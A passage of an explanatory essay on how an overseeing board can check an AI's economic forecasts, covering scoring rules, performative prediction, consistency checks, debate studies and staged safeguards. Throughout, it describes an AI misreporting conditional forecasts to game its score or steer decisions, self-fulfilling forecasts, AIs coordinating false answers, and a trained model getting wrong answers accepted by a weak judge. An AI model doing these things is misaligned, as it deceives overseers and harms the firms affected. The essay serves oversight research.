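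An overseer would therefore want systems that have different developers, data and rewards, and that can't communicate. The overseer should also collect their forecasts at the same time, as Feinberg and Stewart's test requires. These precautions reduce the risk of coordination but don't remove it, because two capable systems with the same interest might separately work out that they should give the same false answer.

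### Tests that take too much computing to fool

Sandroni proved that a strategy for passing without knowledge exists, but not that anyone could compute it. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2006) designed tests that would be extremely hard to fool. In one, the tester writes 1 for each rainy day and 0 for each dry day, and reads the result as a number followed by a proposed list of its prime factors. The forecaster passes unless the list is correct and the forecasts made after the number appeared gave that list a probability of less than, say, 5 per cent.

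The test is quick to run, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will fail it less than 5 per cent of the time, because a list with a true chance that small will seldom appear. But to pass on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster would have to give at least 5 per cent to the correct factors of any number. Such a forecaster could then factor huge numbers by drawing several dozen guesses from its forecasts and checking each one by multiplication. Nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, and much of today's encryption depends on that difficulty.

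Fortnow and Vohra go too far in suggesting that Sandroni's result may therefore have little relevance to testing practical forecasting methods. *Expressible inspections* (2013) reports that researchers have found a fast method of fooling every calibration test. And the factoring test would be useless for foundries, because a record of closures almost never encodes a number and its factors, so every forecaster would pass.

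Fortnow and Vohra also prove, roughly, that for any limit on a forecaster's computing power, a tester with somewhat more power can design a test that the forecaster can't pass without knowledge of what it is forecasting. This could help a large laboratory check a small model, but a board overseeing a superintelligence would probably have less computing power than the system it was testing.

### Claims about the option not taken

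Instead of passing or failing the AI, the board could reward it for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. The Brier score is one. If the AI believes that a foundry has a 30 per cent chance of closing and states a probability of q, its expected score is

0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.3)²

This is lowest, and therefore best, when q is 0.3. An AI that wanted only a low score would use the payment records and report honestly. But the argument assumes that the board scores every forecast, that the forecasts don't affect the outcomes, and that the AI has no other interest in what the board does.

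A conditional forecast breaks the first of these assumptions if the board uses it to choose an action. Suppose the manufacturer can either cut a foundry's orders gradually or stop them at once, and will choose whichever option the AI says is less likely to close the foundry. The AI believes the risk of closure is 30 per cent if the orders are cut gradually and 90 per cent if they stop at once.

| | Stated risk if gradual | Stated risk if immediate | Board's choice | AI's expected Brier score |
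|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts | 30% | 90% | Gradual | 0.21 |
| False claim about the gradual option | 95% | 90% | Immediate | 0.09 |

The false claim more than halves the AI's expected score, because a closure that is nearly certain is easier to predict. The board will never find out, because it doesn't cut the orders gradually and so can't score the false forecast. It can score only the AI's honest forecast of 90 per cent for the option the board chose. This can happen even if the AI has no wish for the foundry to close and only wants a good score.

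The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in 2010. It also affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. In these markets, traders forecast the result of each option and an organisation uses the forecasts to choose one. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that an organisation that always takes the option with the best forecast may fail to reward honesty, whichever scoring rule it uses.

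Yiling Chen and co-authors proposed choosing partly at random. The board could take the option with the lower stated risk nine times in ten and the other option one time in ten. It would then divide the AI's score by the probability with which it took that option. If S and S′ are the scores the AI expects on the likelier and the less likely option, its overall expected score is

0.9 × (S/0.9) + 0.1 × (S′/0.1) = S + S′

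Both forecasts now count equally, and the AI can't improve its score by changing which option the board prefers. Honest forecasts have an expected total score of 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30. If the AI claims a 95 per cent risk for the gradual option, the expected total rises to about 0.72.

The drawback is that the board must sometimes do what it believes to be harmful. One time in ten it will stop the orders at once, which carries a 90 per cent risk that the foundry closes, compared with 30 per cent if it cuts them gradually. Over 100 such decisions, about six more foundries will close than if it had always cut orders gradually. If the board takes the worse option only one time in a hundred, the expected number of extra closures falls to 0.6. But it then multiplies the AI's score on that option by 100, and the AI's only incentive to forecast that option honestly comes from about one decision in every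 100.

The board must also be willing to follow the draw. If the AI expects the board to ignore the draw whenever the harmful option comes up, it will again expect its forecast for that option to go unscored. This is the time consistency problem that Kydland and Prescott described, because once the draw is made, the best decision is always to spare the foundry. Choosing randomly does little harm when the options are nearly equally good or the board can easily reverse them. It is unsuitable when one option might ruin a whole region, although honest forecasts would be most valuable then.

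The board could instead ask the AI only for a recommendation and reward it for the result, for instance with one point for every foundry still open a year later. The AI would then recommend cutting the orders gradually. But the board would have to measure everything it cared about, including harm to distant firms, and it wanted the AI's forecasts partly because it couldn't observe that harm well.

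Even random choice with weighted scores can fail if the AI has its own interest in the decision. According to *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), earlier work on decision markets had assumed that experts have no such interest. In the example, the AI can make an immediate stop look safer, with the least harm to its score, by stating a risk of about 60 per cent for both options and putting the immediate stop slightly lower. Each forecast is then 30 percentage points off, which worsens its expected score by 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, but the chance of an immediate stop rises from 10 to 90 per cent. If the stop is worth more than about 0.23 points to the AI, perhaps because it helps to meet a target for cutting costs, the AI does better by lying.

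### When the score rewards influence

Scoring rules also usually assume that a forecast doesn't change what it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. The assumption fails in the earlier example of a bank's risky borrowers, where the best-scoring forecast was too high. The paper looks for scoring rules that work when forecasts change outcomes.

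*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem is general. The paper counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen after it is published. It proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the only honest forecast doesn't get the best expected score. Under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

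One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it publishes a probability p, the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The honest forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 per cent, but two others have better expected Brier scores:

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
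| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI that optimised only its Brier score would announce that a bank run was certain, and it would nearly always be right because the announcement would cause the run. The newspaper's board would see an excellent record, although the bank would probably have survived an honest forecast of 10 per cent.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove limits on how dishonest the best-scoring forecast can be. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the limit comes from setting the derivative of the expected score to zero:

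p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

Here f′(p) is how many percentage points the true probability moves when the forecast moves by one point. In the example of the risky borrowers, f′(p) was 0.2 and the best-scoring forecast was 83.3 per cent, which is 33.3 points above one half. A fifth of 33.3 is 6.7, the gap between the forecast and the actual default rate of 76.7 per cent. If the true probability never moves by more than 0.2 points for each point on the forecast, the AI's stated probability can't be more than 10 points off.

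This is reassuring about forecasts that few people act on, but less so about an AI that advises a board. If a small change in the forecast changes the board's decision, the risk to the foundry may jump, and no useful limit applies.

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the error as small as the designer likes. But these rules must penalise the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With an influence of 0.2, their rule for keeping the error below 0.01 (on their measure of distance) penalises small mistakes near 67 per cent about 11 times as heavily as those near 50 per cent. Keeping the error below 0.001 would raise that ratio to about 17 billion. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen reactions, the best-scoring forecasts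 under the Brier score were on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a simple class of scoring rules that discourages forecasters from manipulating yes-or-no outcomes, in a model where the user can audit the forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this model covers only particular ways in which people might react to a forecast.

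Their preferred remedy is to change what the AI optimises. If it were repeatedly retrained to fit each forecast to the outcomes of the last one, it would gain nothing by steering those outcomes, and under suitable conditions its forecasts would become honest. But the honest forecast it settled on could still be harmful. In the bank example, an AI that started at 50 per cent would see a true chance of 47.6 and keep lowering its forecast until it reached 10. If it started at 70, it would see a true chance of 71.8 and end up at 90.

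Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market also gives nearly honest forecasts if each trader has little effect on the price. An overseer could therefore combine many AI systems so that none had much influence alone. But if the systems coordinated, together they would have as much influence as a single AI making the forecast by itself.

Earlier researchers proposed asking the AI about a world that its forecast can't affect. For instance, a newspaper could withhold a randomly chosen tenth of its forecasts until the outcome was known, and score only those. The AI would then score best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. For the bank, that might be a 5 per cent chance of a run. The forecast would be honest, but depositors who see it in print want to know how likely a run is now that it has been published.

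## Experiments and working practice in checking an AI's economic claims

A purchasing board can't score an AI's forecasts until the outcomes are known, and it may have to decide before then. It can still check whether the forecasts contradict one another, even if it knows nothing about the industry. For example, if an AI gives a foundry a 10 per cent chance of closing within one year and a 7 per cent chance of closing within two, at least one of those figures is wrong.

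### Forecasts that contradict each other

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put four checks of this kind to OpenAI's GPT-4. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 per cent. Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. A total that can only grow, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, can't be lower in a forecast for 2032 than in one for 2028. And conditional forecasts must obey Bayes' rule:

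P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

If an AI says that a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing and that a recession would follow the failure 80 per cent of the time, it implies a 4 per cent chance of both. If it also puts the overall chance of a recession at 20 per cent, then to be consistent it must say that the bank would fail in 20 per cent of recessions.

In 11 per cent of cases, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to a total more than 20 percentage points away from 100. By similar standards, it failed 13 per cent of the checks on rewording, 16 per cent of those on growing totals and 59 per cent of those on Bayes' rule.

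Even systems far better than people occasionally give contradictory answers. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that no human can beat, on 200,000 positions without pawns. Rotating such a board can't change who is winning, but it changed the engine's evaluation by more than a quarter of the full scale in about 0.09 per cent of cases. A deliberate search for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

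Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the list to ten checks and measured each failure by the profit a gambler could make from it. Suppose an AI gives a foundry a 60 per cent chance of closing and a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and will bet at those odds. A gambler can sell it a bet on each outcome, each paying £1 if it wins, for £1.10 in total. Exactly one bet will win, so the gambler makes 10p. The researchers' measure uses a slightly different betting scheme, which penalises the same gap more heavily near 0 or 100 per cent. Probabilities of 89 and 1 per cent for opposite events score more than five times as badly as 60 and 50, although both pairs miss 100 by ten points. The heavier penalty suits a board that is mainly worried about small risks of serious harm.

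Models that failed more of these checks generally had worse Brier scores, but the correlation varied by check. It was as high as 0.92 for the rule that the chance of two events together equals the chance of one times the chance of the other given the first. For the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to one, it was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited range of models and that the correlation is partly due to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

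Making a forecaster consistent doesn't necessarily make it accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5.1 system with access to news forecast events on ForecastBench and related events, then tried several ways to reconcile its answers. Two methods removed every contradiction the researchers measured. Moving the probabilities to a nearby consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8 per cent, while having a language model with no special training reconcile them worsened it by 4.0 per cent. The best method, a model trained to read the forecaster's reasoning as well as its numbers, improved the score by 9.3 per cent and removed 82 to 90 per cent of the inconsistency.

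It is unclear how common contradictions are in current systems. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models handle mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. But Yuan and colleagues found many contradictions in a newer model, perhaps because their system answered each question separately. Combining models can also create contradictions. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), which studies agents built from several components, lists forecasts of the parties' chances of winning the 2026 New York governor's race that added up to about 134 per cent.

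A dishonest AI can also give consistent answers. Suppose an AI knows that a foundry's savings would last two months but answers every question as if they would last two years. Its forecasts would all fit that false figure, so it would pass the consistency checks. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites several studies in which training made language models' probabilities more coherent, so the checks may also get easier to pass. Passing a check is therefore only weak evidence that the forecasts are honest, though failing one is still good evidence that something is wrong.

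### Judges who know less than the AI

The board could also use a method called debate, in which two AIs defend opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge, human or machine, decides which answer is right. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser told to defend an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people to judge factual claims about Covid-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used little-known scientific and technological developments. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements before and after the AIs made their case.

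| Experiment | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Debate helped in both experiments, but 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. The single adviser had a small effect on average, but it could be seriously misleading. When Rahman and colleagues' adviser argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge switched about half the time. A purchasing board that hears only from the AI that made the proposal is in much the same position as that judge.

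Checking the adviser's claims independently may not be enough either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) let participants research GPT-4's answers online. The participants became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

Results with AI judges are mixed. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a possible reason. They had weaker models judge whether a stronger model had solved programming and logic problems, sometimes with another AI as a critic. The critic improved the judge in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a combined measure of recognising right and wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better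 than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. One critique helped about as much as a full debate, so a board might get most of the benefit by asking a second AI to critique the proposal once.

A stronger AI can also learn to exploit a weak judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model accepted its answer. The model soon learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its accuracy fell. Adding an opposing critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. But the researchers had to limit the length of the critiques, because the critic had begun to win almost every argument by writing more.

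The AIs could instead work through their disagreement together. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this approach beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average for the weakest judges but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones. The approach would be unsafe for the purchasing board if both AIs benefited from the switch.

None of these debate experiments asked a judge to assess an economic forecast. Their questions had known answers, so a debater could point to a line of code that failed or a study that contradicted a claim. If one AI gives a foundry a 4 per cent chance of closing and another gives it 15, both may cite true facts, and no single fact shows which estimate is right. The board would probably learn more from a debate about something it can look up, such as how much of the foundry's output goes to one customer.

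### How well people predict the cost of regulations

People have long checked similar economic claims. American agencies usually estimate what a major regulation will cost before they issue it, and economists have sometimes gone back to measure what it did cost. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson did this for 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999). The estimate of total direct costs was too high for 12 of the rules and too low for 6. These counts don't measure the size of the errors, so a few large underestimates could outweigh many small overestimates. Most later surveys have also found that overestimates are more common.

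Many of the estimates were wrong about how much would change rather than about the cost of each change. Suppose an agency expects a rule to remove 100,000 tonnes of pollution at £50 a tonne, or £5 million in total. If firms remove only 60,000 tonnes at that price, the true cost is £3 million. The agency got the price right but overestimated the total cost by 67 per cent, and it overestimated the benefits too. Harrington and colleagues' *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000) traces such errors to incomplete compliance and to the difficulty of knowing what would have happened without the rule. Where agencies overestimated the cost per unit, an important reason was that firms had found cheaper methods nobody expected.

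This was the easier part of the problem, because the costs fell directly on firms that the agency knew it was regulating. A board worried about a foundry two steps down a supply chain needs an estimate for a firm it may never have heard of. Few people check even the direct costs afterwards. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined studies of 13 major rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Most of the studies looked at how firms had complied, and only a few provided evidence about the total cost.

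The board can't assume that an AI would err on the side of caution, as the agencies did. An AI with a target for cutting costs has a reason to understate harm to other firms. But if the board kept a record of the AI's estimates and of what happened to those firms, it could find out whether the estimates tended to be too high or too low and correct for it.

### Safeguards that need no forecast

Regulators don't rely entirely on their cost estimates. According to Legal Planet (2022), regulations often contain escape hatches in case compliance costs much more than expected. An overseer can similarly limit what an AI does without predicting the consequences, by capping the size of each action, introducing changes in stages, preferring reversible steps, or stopping the AI automatically when something looks wrong.

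Financial markets use all of these, and the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 shows how a badly designed limit can fail. At 2.32 that afternoon, the investment firm Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion according to Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash*. The official report, quoted by Mother Jones (2010), says the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first. As trading volume rose, the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion, according to CNNMoney (2010).

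The program did have a cap, but its own sales could raise it. A limit of 9 per cent of volume allows sales of 900 contracts a minute when volume is 10,000 a minute. If traders pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 20,000, the limit rises to 1,800, although nobody new wants to buy. A fixed limit of 900 contracts a minute would not have risen, and an order to stop selling after a 2 per cent fall in price would have ended the program early. For the same reason, a board should cap an AI's orders at a fixed tonnage rather than a share of market volume, which the AI can raise by trading.

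An automatic halt worked better. The Chicago exchange's system paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price then began to recover, although many individual shares kept falling. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring brokers to check orders before they reach the market and block any that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. Such a check might not have stopped Waddell & Reed, whose sale was intentional and probably within its means.

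These safeguards work best when harm appears quickly in a number that somebody is watching. A foundry that loses £20,000 a month and has £180,000 in savings will close after nine months, so a three-month trial will end before the closure shows. Small steps can also add up. An AI that may cut a supplier's orders by no more than 5 per cent a month can still cut them by 46 per cent in a year. If ten manufacturers use similar AIs, each AI can stay within its cap while their combined cuts ruin a shared supplier.

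Some laws already require part of this. European Union rules require financial firms that trade by algorithm to set limits and to keep their systems from contributing to a disorderly market. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including foreseeable harm to society as a whole that can spread widely. But the trading rules cover financial markets, not purchasing, and closing one foundry would probably do too little harm to count as a systemic risk under the Act.

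### The purchasing case in full

Suppose the AI recommends that the manufacturer drop its parts maker, which would save £200,000 a year. As in the earlier supply-chain example, the manufacturer buys 40 per cent of the parts maker's output, and a foundry sells half of its output to the parts maker.

The board should begin with facts it can check. It asks the AI to name every firm that would lose more than 2 per cent of its sales, say how much each would lose, and list any customers that depend on those firms. If tax records or a supply map are available, the board can work out for itself that the foundry would lose about 20 per cent of its sales. If the AI left the foundry off its list, the board has caught a serious omission without forecasting anything. If the board has neither source, it can ask the parts maker who its main suppliers are, though the parts maker may exaggerate the damage.

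Next, the board asks for the foundry's chance of closing within a year under each option. The AI estimates 3 per cent if the manufacturer keeps the parts maker and 4 per cent if it drops it. The board then asks a separate copy of the AI, which hasn't seen these answers, for the foundry's risk if a coin toss decided the matter. The answer should be 3.5 per cent, the average of the two. An answer of 10 per cent would contradict the earlier estimates, because if the risk is 3 per cent when the manufacturer keeps the parts maker, it would have to be 17 per cent when it drops it. The board couldn't tell which figure was wrong, but the 4 per cent is the one that helped the proposal.

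The board also asks another developer's AI to look for mistakes in the proposal, and checks the objections it can. This may uncover an omitted customer or a wrong sales figure. Neither AI can tell the board for certain whether the foundry could find another buyer, how long its savings would last, or whether its owner would rather retire.

If the board still doesn't know after all this whether the risk would be 4 or 17 per cent, it may not need to know. If it values the harm from a closure at £3 million, the switch adds £30,000 of expected harm if the risk rises by one percentage point to 4 per cent, and £420,000 if it rises by 14 points to 17 per cent. A switch that saved £1 million would be worth making either way, although the manufacturer would get the savings and the foundry's workers would bear the harm. A switch that saved only £200,000 would be worth making only if the risk were 4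 per cent.

Proceeding in steps is most useful in this case. The board could cut the parts maker's orders by a quarter of their present level at the start of each quarter, while keeping the right to restore them. It would still get 62.5 per cent of the first year's savings, or £125,000, so caution would cost £75,000. After the first cut, the foundry's sales should fall by about 5 per cent. If they fall by 12 per cent, the supply map is wrong or something else is happening, and the board should stop until it knows which. It should also stop if the foundry starts paying its suppliers late. The board should write these conditions down before the first cut, when it has no savings to lose by stopping.

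Announcing the whole schedule in advance would give the parts maker and the foundry time to find other customers. It could also frighten the foundry's bank into calling in a loan, so the board might first ask the parts maker how its suppliers are financed.

If no firm would lose more than 2 per cent of its sales and the old contract is easy to restore, the manufacturer can reasonably switch at once. The board should refuse if the AI won't supply the facts behind its forecasts, or if a closure could do great damage that gradual steps wouldn't reveal in time. For example, the foundry might be the only maker of castings for a region's waterworks pumps and might close without warning.

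Refusing a change also has side effects. The supplier that would have won the contract buys its metal from another foundry, which may also be short of work. A board will overlook such firms if it asks only who the change would harm.
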